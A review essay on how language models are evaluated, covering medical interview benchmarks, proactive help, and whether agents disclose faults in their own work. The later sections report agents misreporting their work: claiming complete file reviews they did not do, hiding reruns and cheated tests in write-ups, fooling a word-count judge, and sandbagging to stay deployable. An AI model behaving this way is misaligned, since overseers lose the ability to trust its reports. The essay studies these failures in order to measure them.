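If a model scores 20 per cent when given only the patient's complaint, 50 per cent when it must ask for the rest, and 80 per cent when given the full case, it has closed half the gap by asking questions. An evaluator needs the complaint-only score to tell how much of the 50 per cent the model would have got by guessing from the complaint, and the full-case score to tell whether the 50 per cent just reflects too little medical knowledge.

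### From vignette to interview

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, used their CRAFT-MD method to run all three conditions on 2,000 cases, most of them from questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A language model played the patient. It was given the vignette and told to answer in one sentence of plain language and reveal only what was asked. The model under test had to ask one short question at a time until it was completely confident. GPT-4 then checked its diagnosis against the correct one. The table gives the results when the models had to name the disease themselves.

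| Model | Complaint only | Questioning | Full case | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13.3% | 26.4% | 48.6% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.3% | 16.9% | 37.5% | 18% |
| Mistral-v2-7b | 5.6% | 6.6% | 22.2% | 6% |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 6.5% | 6.6% | 16.9% | 1% |

GPT-4 closed just over a third of the gap by asking questions, and the two small open models gained almost nothing. Multiple-choice answers made the problem harder to see. When choosing from four diagnoses, GPT-4 was right 52 per cent of the time from the complaint alone and 63 per cent after an interview.

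Dermatologists also read 180 of the conversations about skin disease. They judged that GPT-4 had gathered a complete relevant history in 71 per cent of its conversations, LLaMA in 51 per cent, GPT-3.5 in 31 per cent and Mistral in 9 per cent. LLaMA gathered a complete history more often than GPT-3.5, although its diagnoses were less accurate even when it had the full case.

### One headache, two interviews

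*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases for this kind of test, includes two condensed interviews with the same patient that show how a few questions can decide a diagnosis. The example does not name a model. The case comes from a published report of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness in both eyes if untreated. The case file lists a tender scalp, jaw pain when chewing and changes in vision. The patient opens both interviews with "I've had this headache for about three weeks. It won't go away."

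One examiner asks about problems with the patient's scalp, jaw and eyesight, hears yes each time, and names the right disease. The other first suspects a migraine or tension headache and asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history. The patient answers truthfully, but nothing contradicts that suspicion, so the examiner diagnoses a tension headache. The second examiner might well have made the right diagnosis from a vignette that mentioned the jaw and eyesight problems.

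Chouayfati and colleagues call this anchoring, which they define as asking only about symptoms that fit one wrong diagnosis. The interviewers whom Snyder and Swann studied similarly looked for evidence in favour of the hypothesis they had been given. Another proposed measure, premature closure, applies when a model commits to a diagnosis before it has asked about enough of the symptoms that matter. Symptoms that always accompany the disease have the highest weight, 1, and very rare ones have a weight of 0.1. A model that guesses correctly without asking about enough symptoms earns no credit for reliability.

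The dataset draws on 1.3 million synthetic cases, about 68,000 real emergency visits and 415 cases from published reports. To stop the simulated patient from inventing symptoms, one model writes the patient's possible answers in advance and another picks from them during the interview. Chouayfati and colleagues have not yet scored any models with the dataset.

OpenAI's o1-preview made similar omissions in a real interview reported in *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It asked a simulated patient with abdominal pain about vomiting and fever, but did not properly establish how bad the pain was, whether it spread or what brought it on. Those details help to tell appendicitis from an inflamed gallbladder.

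### How much the models find out

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Dialogue That Heals*, tested models on more difficult simulated patients. They split nearly 3,000 patient profiles into small facts, about 24 per profile on average, and had GPT-4o-mini play the patients. It could reveal at most three facts per reply, and sometimes played the patients as vague, forgetful or upset. Each interview lasted at most ten rounds. The tested models only asked the questions, and GPT-5 made every diagnosis from the resulting conversation.

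GPT-5 was right in 40.4 per cent of cases when given only the patient's complaint and in 85.2 per cent when given the full profile. With GPT-4o's interviews, it scored 69.2 per cent, so GPT-4o's questions closed 64 per cent of the gap. It scored 66.2 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4's interviews and 65.0 per cent with those of the much smaller Qwen3-8B. With interviews by DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model than Qwen3-8B, it scored only 55.5 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 asked about five questions per patient, half as many as Qwen3-8B.

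The best score for information coverage, which is meant to be the share of relevant facts that the model uncovered, was 0.385. This is better than it sounds, because a patient who reveals three facts in each of ten replies can reveal only 30, and the exam-based profiles, the largest group, contain 36 on average. Some facts also matter more than others. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest coverage in the main comparison, but GPT-4o's questions led to more correct diagnoses.

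*AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, on patients built from the hospital records of 437 adults. Each model could ask up to 15 questions, one at a time, before giving a diagnosis and treatment plan. GPT-5 acted as the judge, starting from a maximum of five points and deducting points for specific failures.

| Model | Manner of questioning | Information coverage | Consultations omitting past medical history | Correct diagnosis |
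|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.99 | 2.48 | 93% | 61% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 4.85 | 2.85 | 66% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.91 | 2.98 | 67% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.98 | 2.77 | 83% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 4.87 | 2.71 | 66% | 46% |

Most of the models omitted past medical history more often than any other topic. They also failed to follow up uncertain answers in 90 to 99 per cent of consultations. Yet the five models in the table seldom repeated a question, and GPT-5.5's manner of questioning was almost faultless. Someone who judged the interviews by how professional they sounded would have missed these failures.

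The omissions did not always lead to a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5.5 left out past medical history more often than any other model except DeepSeek-V3, but it had the highest score for diagnostic reasoning, 3.55 out of 5. The judge came from the same family of models, which may have raised that score. A doctor would still want to know about earlier illnesses before prescribing, so an evaluator should report omissions and diagnoses separately.

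### Failing to ask and failing to reason

A model may give a wrong diagnosis after an interview because it never obtained the deciding fact, or because it obtained the fact and drew the wrong conclusion. Gong and colleagues tested questioning separately from diagnosis by having one model diagnose from all the interviews. Giving every model the same interview tests their reasoning instead.

*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model started with a one-sentence referral and had up to 50 turns to question the patient or order examinations and tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the patient and returned test results from the original case. GLM 5.3 Flash, an open model, did best, so Ravenda and colleagues gave its transcripts, without its final diagnosis, to the other six models. The scores below count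 partly correct diagnoses as correct.

| Model | Full case | Own interview | GLM's interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |

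Llama 4 Scout's accuracy doubled when it did not have to conduct the interview. GPT-6 Luna ranked first at diagnosis when given the full case but third when it had to gather the facts itself. The number of turns used did not explain which models succeeded, since GPT-6 Luna and Gemma both used nearly all of their 50 turns but scored more than 20 points apart.

The full-case scores also hid a large difference between DeepSeek and Gemini, which were 0.4 points apart when they had all the facts and 11.8 points apart when they had to ask for them. This compression affected particular pairs more than the whole field. The gap between the best and worst models grew only from 28.8 to 32.5 points when they had to ask. In CRAFT-MD, that gap shrank from 31.7 to 19.8 points because the interviews left every model with a low score.

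Ravenda and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is gathering information. The evidence for this is good, but the swap to GLM's transcripts probably overstates this weakness. The transcripts included GLM's written interpretations of medical images, so the weaker models received some of its reasoning as well as its questions. The order of the questions may also have provided clues to GLM's working diagnosis. GPT-6 Luna recovered only about a quarter of its loss, so either GLM had also missed important facts or the full case was easier for some other reason.

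To sort out a single failure, an evaluator can take these steps:

1. Check whether the deciding facts appear in the transcript.
2. If they do, give the model a short summary of everything the patient revealed. If it now gets the answer right, its difficulty was in putting together facts scattered across many messages. If it is still wrong, it failed to reason from what it had.
3. If they don't, add the missing facts and run the case again. If the model now gets the answer right, it had failed to ask. If it is still wrong, better questions would not have been enough.

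Johri and colleagues tried such summaries on all their cases. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 62.7 to 66.9 per cent with multiple-choice answers but barely changed without them, so having the facts scattered through the dialogue explains little of its loss in accuracy. Niu and colleagues compared all consultations with the 190 in which the models had gathered enough information. Every model scored higher for diagnostic reasoning in the 190, but only by 0.15 to 0.28 points out of five. Easier cases may account for some of that small gap, so asking better questions would not have fixed most of the models' mistakes on this test.

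### How much depends on the script

A model can do badly on these tests for reasons largely unrelated to its questions. The simulated patient might withhold things a real one would mention, or the instructions might confuse the model. For example, when Gong and colleagues made their patient vaguer and more emotional, GPT-4o-mini's information coverage fell from 0.513 to 0.395 and its accuracy from 57.6 to 51.4 per cent. Li and colleagues had to exclude DeepSeek-R1 from the history-taking test because it did not follow the instructions, although it had the best results on their other two tests.

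Some CRAFT-MD vignettes included examination findings and laboratory results, but the prompt told the model to ask about symptoms, medical history, medication and family. A model that followed the prompt closely would have had no reason to ask for a blood test. Johri and colleagues also marked a model wrong if it declined to choose a diagnosis because the interview had not revealed enough, although declining could be sensible in a real clinic.

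Researchers defend using a patient that volunteers little on the grounds that a more forthcoming one would reward models that ask few questions. Ravenda and colleagues also point out that every model faces the same patient, so the script alone cannot explain why one model does better than another. The script could still favour a particular style of questioning. Dermatologists who checked the CRAFT-MD patient found its answers relevant and complete 94 per cent of the time, and most of the incomplete ones came when the model had asked several things at once. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* reports the same drop in accuracy with neurosurgery exam questions.

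Having doctors interview the same patients is a stronger check, because doctors would also do badly if the script made the task impossible. In the test by Li and colleagues, the best model, o1-preview, scored 55 out of 100 for history-taking, lower than the score for doctors with under five years' experience. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a similar setup, in which doctors and models question one simulated patient who can use only an approved set of facts.

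The full-case score can also mislead, because people usually write up a case after they know the diagnosis, and the details they include may point towards it. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compared different descriptions of the same 1,053 cases. Models diagnosed much more accurately from benchmark-style summaries than from the information on record when the patient arrived. Part of the gap between full-case and interview scores may therefore come from hints that no question could have elicited at the time.

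Training can improve a model's ability to ask questions. In *Note2Chat*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) turned medical notes into practice interviews and used these to train a small open model. Its first-choice diagnosis was right 21 percentage points more often than GPT-4o's on cases drawn from ten diseases. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the test, since the model had practised on simulated patients. An evaluator can reduce this advantage by giving every model a few practice cases first, and can exclude any model that fails a case requiring only one obvious question.

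Neither *AIPatient Arena* nor *Hx2Dx* tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may ask better questions. Among the models they did test, even recent ones that diagnose well from a complete case are much less accurate when they have to collect the facts themselves.

### Twenty questions

Games make it possible to score the questions exactly. Suppose that a program secretly picks one of 64 animals and the model may ask only yes-or-no questions. If the answer will be yes with probability *p*, the question is expected to provide

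*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits of information. A question that splits the animals evenly, such as whether the animal is a mammal when half of them are, provides one bit, and six such questions always find the answer. "Is it a penguin?" provides about 0.12 bits. A model that guessed one animal at a time would need about 32 questions on average.

The program can also track which animals still fit the answers, which makes it possible to distinguish poor questioning from poor reasoning without a judge. If only the penguin fits and the model says "ostrich", it has made a reasoning error. If eight animals still fit when the model stops, it has asked too few questions or poor ones, and even perfect reasoning would give it only a one-in-eight chance of naming the right animal.

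But the model is told in the rules of the game that something is missing and that it should ask. The medical tests do the same by giving it the role of a doctor taking a history. Nobody told the tenant's model that her request was incomplete. To test whether a model notices missing information, an evaluator can remove a necessary number from a reasoning problem without saying so. For example, a question might give a train's departure time and the length of the journey in kilometres, then ask when it arrives, so that the model needs to ask for the speed. As with vague requests, the test should include some complete problems too. A model can be good at interviewing and still fail to notice that information is missing. GPT-5.5 scored 4.99 out of 5 for its manner of questioning when Niu and colleagues told it to interview a patient, but its predecessor, GPT-5.4, rarely asked anything when Zhang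 and colleagues gave it vague everyday requests.

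## Tests of what a model says without being asked

To test whether a model will warn a user about something she hasn't mentioned, or admit that it skipped part of its work, an evaluator has to set up a conversation in which there is something worth saying but no one asks for it.

### Help that nobody requested

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models offer useful help that the user has not requested. In one of its conversations, a user who has been preparing a video installation says the paperwork is finished and the next job is loading the car. One reply wishes the user a safe drive. Another suggests packing in reverse order, so that the projector stand and extension cord come out first. Both replies are friendly, but only the second uses what the user has said to offer something new.

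In each conversation, the user has a goal that they never state. For example, a shop worker asks for a one-page summary of eight weeks of till and waste figures, but really wants to prepare for a meeting with the manager and ask for more responsibility. The worker later mentions that the manager has scheduled a 15-minute meeting and that they keep weekly notes on problems fixed at the till. An attentive assistant could work out what the summary is for and help with the meeting.

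A language model called the Planner chooses which detail the user reveals next, with at most one important detail per message. A second language model writes the user's messages in one of 24 styles, from terse and hostile to chatty. The tested model sees only the conversation. The Planner also chooses which of the tested model's replies to score, and before each of those replies it writes down what would earn a pass, partial credit or a fail. This stops the judge, another language model, from deciding afterwards that whatever the tested model said was what the user needed. The judge must also quote the words that justify each score.

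Early in the conversation, the model passes if it infers an unstated need from a single detail. In the middle, it has to combine several details. Near the end, the user says the task is done, and the model has to add something useful that draws on an earlier detail. Marking is most lenient at this stage, but "let me know if you need anything else" always fails.

The test has 198 conversations with 624 scored points, and Harfi and colleagues ran it on 16 models. The table gives pass rates for six of them.

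| Model | One detail | Several details | After the task is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.7% | 75.4% | 37.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.1% | 58.6% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.9% | 63.0% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2% | 65.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 33.8% | 18.5% | 8.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67.4% | 64.4% | 7.4% |

After the task was done, GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 37.2 per cent, and 14 of the 16 models passed less than 20 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 scored almost the same on picking up a single detail but were 30 points apart at this final stage. A test that stopped once the user had what she asked for would miss most of that difference. Harfi and colleagues sorted 1,079 of the final-stage failures and found that 44 per cent were pleasant sign-offs and 45 per cent repeated work the model had already delivered.

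The closing scores were also only loosely related to general ability. Six standard benchmarks in subjects such as science, coding and mathematics had an average correlation of 0.83 with each other but only 0.51 with the closing scores. This may be partly because 15 of the 16 models passed between 1 and 23 per cent of the time, which leaves little variation in the scores. With so few models, the true correlation between the benchmarks and the closing scores could plausibly be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.71.

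To test whether users would want this extra help, Harfi and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the marking rules and had it rewrite its closing replies. Eight people then compared the new replies with the originals, and preferred the new ones in 80 per cent of the 144 comparisons in which they had a preference. This is good evidence that Gemini could give such help when told to but usually didn't otherwise. It is weaker evidence that people want the help, because the raters had to choose the reply that was "more helpful and proactive", which is close to a description of the new ones. They were also reading about somebody else's task, and a user who has just said that she is finished may have less patience for extra help.

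GPT-5.4 planned the conversations and judged the replies, so it may have favoured models from the same company. On a sample of 50 conversations, GPT-5.5's lead over the runner-up at the closing stage was 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as judge, 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6. The closing stage was the hardest for every model under all three judges. In a separate check on 45 replies from all three stages, the majority of human raters gave the same mark as GPT-5.4 on 29 and were within one step on 42. The low closing scores are therefore more trustworthy than the size of GPT-5.5's lead.

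Each tested model wrote only the reply at the scored point of a fixed conversation, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written all the earlier replies. The test therefore could not show whether a model would have brought up the packing three messages earlier. When Harfi and colleagues rebuilt 20 conversations with GPT-5.5 in Gemini's place, the ranking of 11 models stayed similar overall (a correlation of 0.80) but less so for the closing replies (0.59). The 198 conversations also come from just 25 situations, each replayed with several styles of user, so they are less varied than 198 separate situations would be.

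### What an overseer does not think to ask

A model's failure to mention a problem can do more harm when the problem is in its own work. People who give an AI agent a long task often read its report and ask a few questions instead of checking all the work, so they can miss faults that the agent doesn't mention and they don't think to ask about.

Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, compared what a model says about missing data when asked with what it says unprompted. He gave GPT-5.6 Sol logs of an agent's work in which a database accepted a broad query but never returned the results. Each log ended with a question from the user that only those results could answer. When Rocchia asked directly whether any data were missing, the model said yes for all 110 logs. He then used 100 of the logs to test how the model answered the user's question.

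| What the answer did | No extra instruction | Told "Be honest in your response." |
|---|---|---|
| Did not mention the missing data | 73 | 9 |
| Mentioned it but answered from the older, narrower results | 25 | 83 |
| Said that it could not answer yet | 2 | 8 |

In this case, a user who asked the right question would have exposed a failure that the model mostly left out of its own account, which counts against any simple claim that user-led formats hide failures. But the question named the kind of fault to look for, and a user who already suspected missing data would have little need to be told about it. Rocchia reports results for the direct question only on logs that had something missing, so a model that always said yes would also have scored 110 out of 110. The model was also reading a log that another call had written, and it might admit a fault there more readily than one of its own.

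The honesty instruction did not make the model raise false alarms. Rocchia made a second version of each log in which the data did come back, and the judge found no invented gap in any of the 400 answers to these logs across all the instructions he tried. The bottom row of the table is less reliable, because Rocchia checked 15 answers that the judge had put in this category and agreed with only 11.

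Rocchia also had the model fill in a form alongside its answer, with a section for anything unresolved. In 70 of the 100 logs, the model wrote on the form that nothing was outstanding. In the other 30, it mentioned the missing data, but it had also done so in the answer, so the form gave readers of the answer no new information. Rocchia had no reason to want this result, because he had designed the form himself.

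In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had agents based on 12 models review sets of files and report on their own work. The tasks included auditing a billing service for security problems and checking mathematical proofs. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even so, 67.9 per cent of the 1,140 reviews missed at least one file, and 80.4 per cent of those incomplete reviews were misleading about the gap. Some didn't mention it, while others claimed that the agent had read everything.

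| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |

The instructions asked the agents to explain how they scoped the review, so these reports were not entirely unprompted, but that general request was not enough to get an accurate account. The two kinds of misleading report also call for different responses. Grok 4.6 mostly didn't mention the gap, so a follow-up question might well reveal it. Claude Opus 5 had usually already answered that question falsely, so an overseer would do better to check which files it opened.

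Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32 per cent for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77 per cent, but their readers knew to look again. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough review laborious and refined them by testing them on Claude Opus, so these rates are probably higher than those for simpler jobs. They also cite evidence of the problem outside their test. For example, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) investigated OpenAI's o3 before its release and found that it claimed actions it had never taken.

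A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way of training AI. Neither came close to matching a recent human method. Both repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes it more likely that one will score well by luck. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its own at all.

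The write-ups also explained the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or that earlier work had inspired them. Owen and Bye describe this as incomplete rather than directly untrue. An overseer who questioned each sentence might have found nothing wrong. She would have needed to ask how many times the model had run the experiment, and the researchers knew to ask that only because they had read the transcripts. The experiment covered only two models on one task, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

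Agents seem less likely to disclose a problem when they have exploited it. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 44 model versions working on tasks whose tests conflicted with the instructions. A keyword search found mentions of the conflict in 18.5 per cent of final reports when the agent had cheated and 72.8 per cent when it had not. The search missed many disclosures that used other words. The corrected estimates are about 51 and 83 per cent, which reduces the gap from about 54 percentage points to about 32.

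### Training a model to confess

An overseer who doesn't know what went wrong can still ask a model where it fell short of what it was supposed to do. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to answer this request. After the main answer, a system message asks for a "confession", in which the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on the main answer can therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and earn a separate one for admitting it.

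In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count was right. Its confession said that it had tried to meet the requirement and failed. The judge that OpenAI used in training was bad at counting words, so the model learned to fool it in the main answers. Its confessions became more accurate, even though the same judge scored them. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is because admitting a fault and pointing to the evidence is easier than inventing a convincing denial.

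Across OpenAI's tests, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of all answers. The rate is higher if only the answers that broke an instruction are counted. If 22 per cent of answers had done so, for instance, the model would have failed to confess in one in five of them. OpenAI also says that most missed confessions happened because the model was confused or had not detected its mistake, and no form of questioning can get a model to report a mistake it has not detected.

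Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later round of training. When the model had behaved badly, the training made it more likely to say plainly that it had broken an instruction, instead of saying it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The instructions said that the model would not be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent. In most of the apparent failures to confess, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not mention doing so to stay below the limit.

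A confession is a reply to a request, so this method does not show whether a model would volunteer the same facts. But an overseer needs to know much less to request a confession than to ask a pointed question about missing data. Barak and colleagues warn that a model might confess to what the report asks about and leave out problems nobody thought to ask about. They consider the model's written reasoning a useful second source when it is readable.

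### Measuring the difference between asking and waiting

An evaluator can measure how much depends on the overseer's questions by giving a model the same faulty work under different requests. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) uses a similar design, in which the model sees the same failed tool each time but receives either a plain request, an instruction not to claim anything unsupported, or a form to fill in. A full test might go like this:

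1. Collect tasks with a known fault that the model can see in its own record, such as a search that never returned or a file that it never opened. The fault should affect what the user wants to know.
2. Make a clean twin of each task in which the search did return or the model did open the file.
3. Copy each conversation at the point where the work ends. In one copy, ask only for the result. In another, ask whether there is anything the user should know before relying on it. In a third, ask directly about the fault. Use separate copies, because a direct question would tip the model off.
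4. Have a judge who can see the record sort the replies into those that omit the fault, those that mention it but carry on as if it didn't matter, and those that make its consequences clear. Have people check a sample from each group.
5. Report how often the model mentions a fault under each request, and how often it reports a nonexistent one in the clean twins.

An overseer should choose a direct question that fits the fault she suspects, and *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) gives examples. If an agent may have overstated its success, she should ask which required outcomes it has established and under what conditions. If it may have cited the wrong evidence, she should ask whether the evidence comes from the source and version named in the report. In both cases she should then check the answer against the record.

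The direct question also helps explain why a model did not mention a fault. If the model admits the fault when asked, it had the information and left it out. If it denies the fault, it may not have noticed it, or it may be hiding it.

Suppose that two models produce these invented results on 100 faulty tasks, with no false alarms on the clean twins.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers the fault | 30 | 70 |
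| Admits it when asked directly | 98 | 80 |

If *u* is the share of faults that a model volunteers, *a* is the share it admits when asked, and *q* is the chance that the overseer thinks of the right question, the share of faults that she learns about is

*u* + *q* × (*a* − *u*)

This assumes that the model would also admit, if asked, any fault that it volunteers, and that she is equally likely to think of the right question for each fault. If she thinks of it one time in five, she learns about 44 of Model A's faults and 72 of Model B's. Model A is the better choice only if she thinks of the right question more than about 69 per cent of the time. An evaluator who wrote the faults into the tasks knows what to ask, so Model A would come first in a test that used only direct questions, although most overseers would be safer with Model B.

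### Conversations that no user steers

When two models talk to each other, no person chooses the subject, asks the questions or decides when to stop. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. One model argued for a position and the other against it. Some debates were between copies of the same model and others between different models.

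Ko and Geiping converted every reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, so that similar replies lie close together. When copies of the same model debated, their replies started out close to those of other models and drifted towards a region typical of that model, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor. When they repeated selected debates, each model's replies ended up in much the same region as before. Replies from different models still moved apart when the copies discussed the topic without taking sides.

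Their main measure of separation is less convincing than the evidence from repeated debates and from the models' styles. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own final replies, and they take any result above 1 to mean that the models end up in different places. All the models scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But the distance between two models' replies already includes the spread within each model's replies, so the result would be above 1 even if both sets of replies had the same centre.

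The models had quite distinct styles. Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the conversation itself, as in "The conversation was real and constrained." A judge scored it 0.331 for this habit on a scale from 0 to 1, while the next-highest model scored 0.116. Its partners began to do the same, and some other models led their partners into flattery. When different models debated, their final replies were on average 24 per cent closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partners, while Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter.

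Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's own 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, in which two copies of the model talked to each other. In about 90 per cent of these conversations, the copies moved from philosophy to thanking each other and then to exchanging symbols, a pattern Anthropic called "spiritual bliss".

A user-led test would probably not reveal any of this, but it is unclear how much it matters to a user with a practical task, such as ending a lease. Even in these debates, the researchers chose the topic and kept both sides talking for 20 turns. A user with a task would change the subject or leave, and would not repeat the model's habits back to it as a copy does. Many of the models were also small or are now old. The findings are more relevant to agents that work together unsupervised, and to tests with a simulated user, whose habits may affect the behaviour the evaluator is trying to measure.

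## Choosing who plays the user

A user-led test would expose different failures depending on who plays the user. A housing lawyer playing a tenant would probably mention the fixed-term lease in her first message, so the model would never need to ask about it. A real tenant might not know that the lease mattered. A paid rater would know whatever the instruction card said but would have no rent at stake. Someone hired to make the model misbehave might ignore the lease and try to get the model to forge a letter from the landlord. A language model playing the tenant might politely recite the whole card at the start.

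### Members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student's sudden severe headache at the cinema. They chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three groups consulted a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Doctors had already agreed on the right course of action for each scenario and drawn up lists of relevant conditions. The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models.

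| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant lists one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

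The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

When ordinary users led these conversations, verified success fell far below what the models achieved alone. This counts against the simple claim that user-led formats make models look better than they are. In this case, the test without a user, which gave the models every fact at once, overstated their ability.

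The table shows that information got lost both on its way to the model and on its way back to the participant. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Participants added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39 per cent were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

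Members of the public also phrase things in ways a test designer would not think of. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A test with a single scripted patient would have produced only one of those replies.

But ordinary users are poor judges of what a model tells them. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". If participants had also scored the models, they could have given high ratings while making wrong decisions, the same kind of inflation as in the tenant's five-star rating.

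The experiment can't show whether a model that led the conversation would have done better, because no group used one. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask more questions. Participants also read about symptoms rather than feeling them. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might leave out something the scenario stated.

### Simulated users

Simulated users are cheap, and an evaluator can run the same one a thousand times. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a language model as the patient, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of conversations, far more often than people did. Their choices also varied much less than people's. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. The simulated patients and the people were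 good at naming conditions in different scenarios.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison using τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. A customer asks an AI agent to change a flight or return an order, and a program checks whether the airline's or shop's database ends up in the right state. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer instead and compared them with 31 simulated users, using the same 165 tasks and the same agent, GPT-5.2.

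The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time when people played the customer. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the role, reaching 77.8 per cent with some. The table compares how people and GPT-4o behaved as the customer, which suggests why the agent did better with models.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
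| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another approach or request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer has to return an air purifier. The agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if available, an order number. The person playing the customer typed just a name and postcode, and needed eight messages to finish the task. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full sentences, said it did not remember the order number, and finished in three messages.

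Simulated users also tended to object less when something went wrong. In another task, the agent had found the wrong flight reservation. The person playing the user refused to confirm the changes and twice wrote "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, in the same role, apologised for not knowing the right reservation and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one. An evaluator will learn little about how an agent handles annoyed customers from a simulated user that accepts mistakes this readily.

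A simulated user that produces lower scores is not necessarily more realistic. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour produced lower success rates than human users did, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated role instructions. One of the models sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

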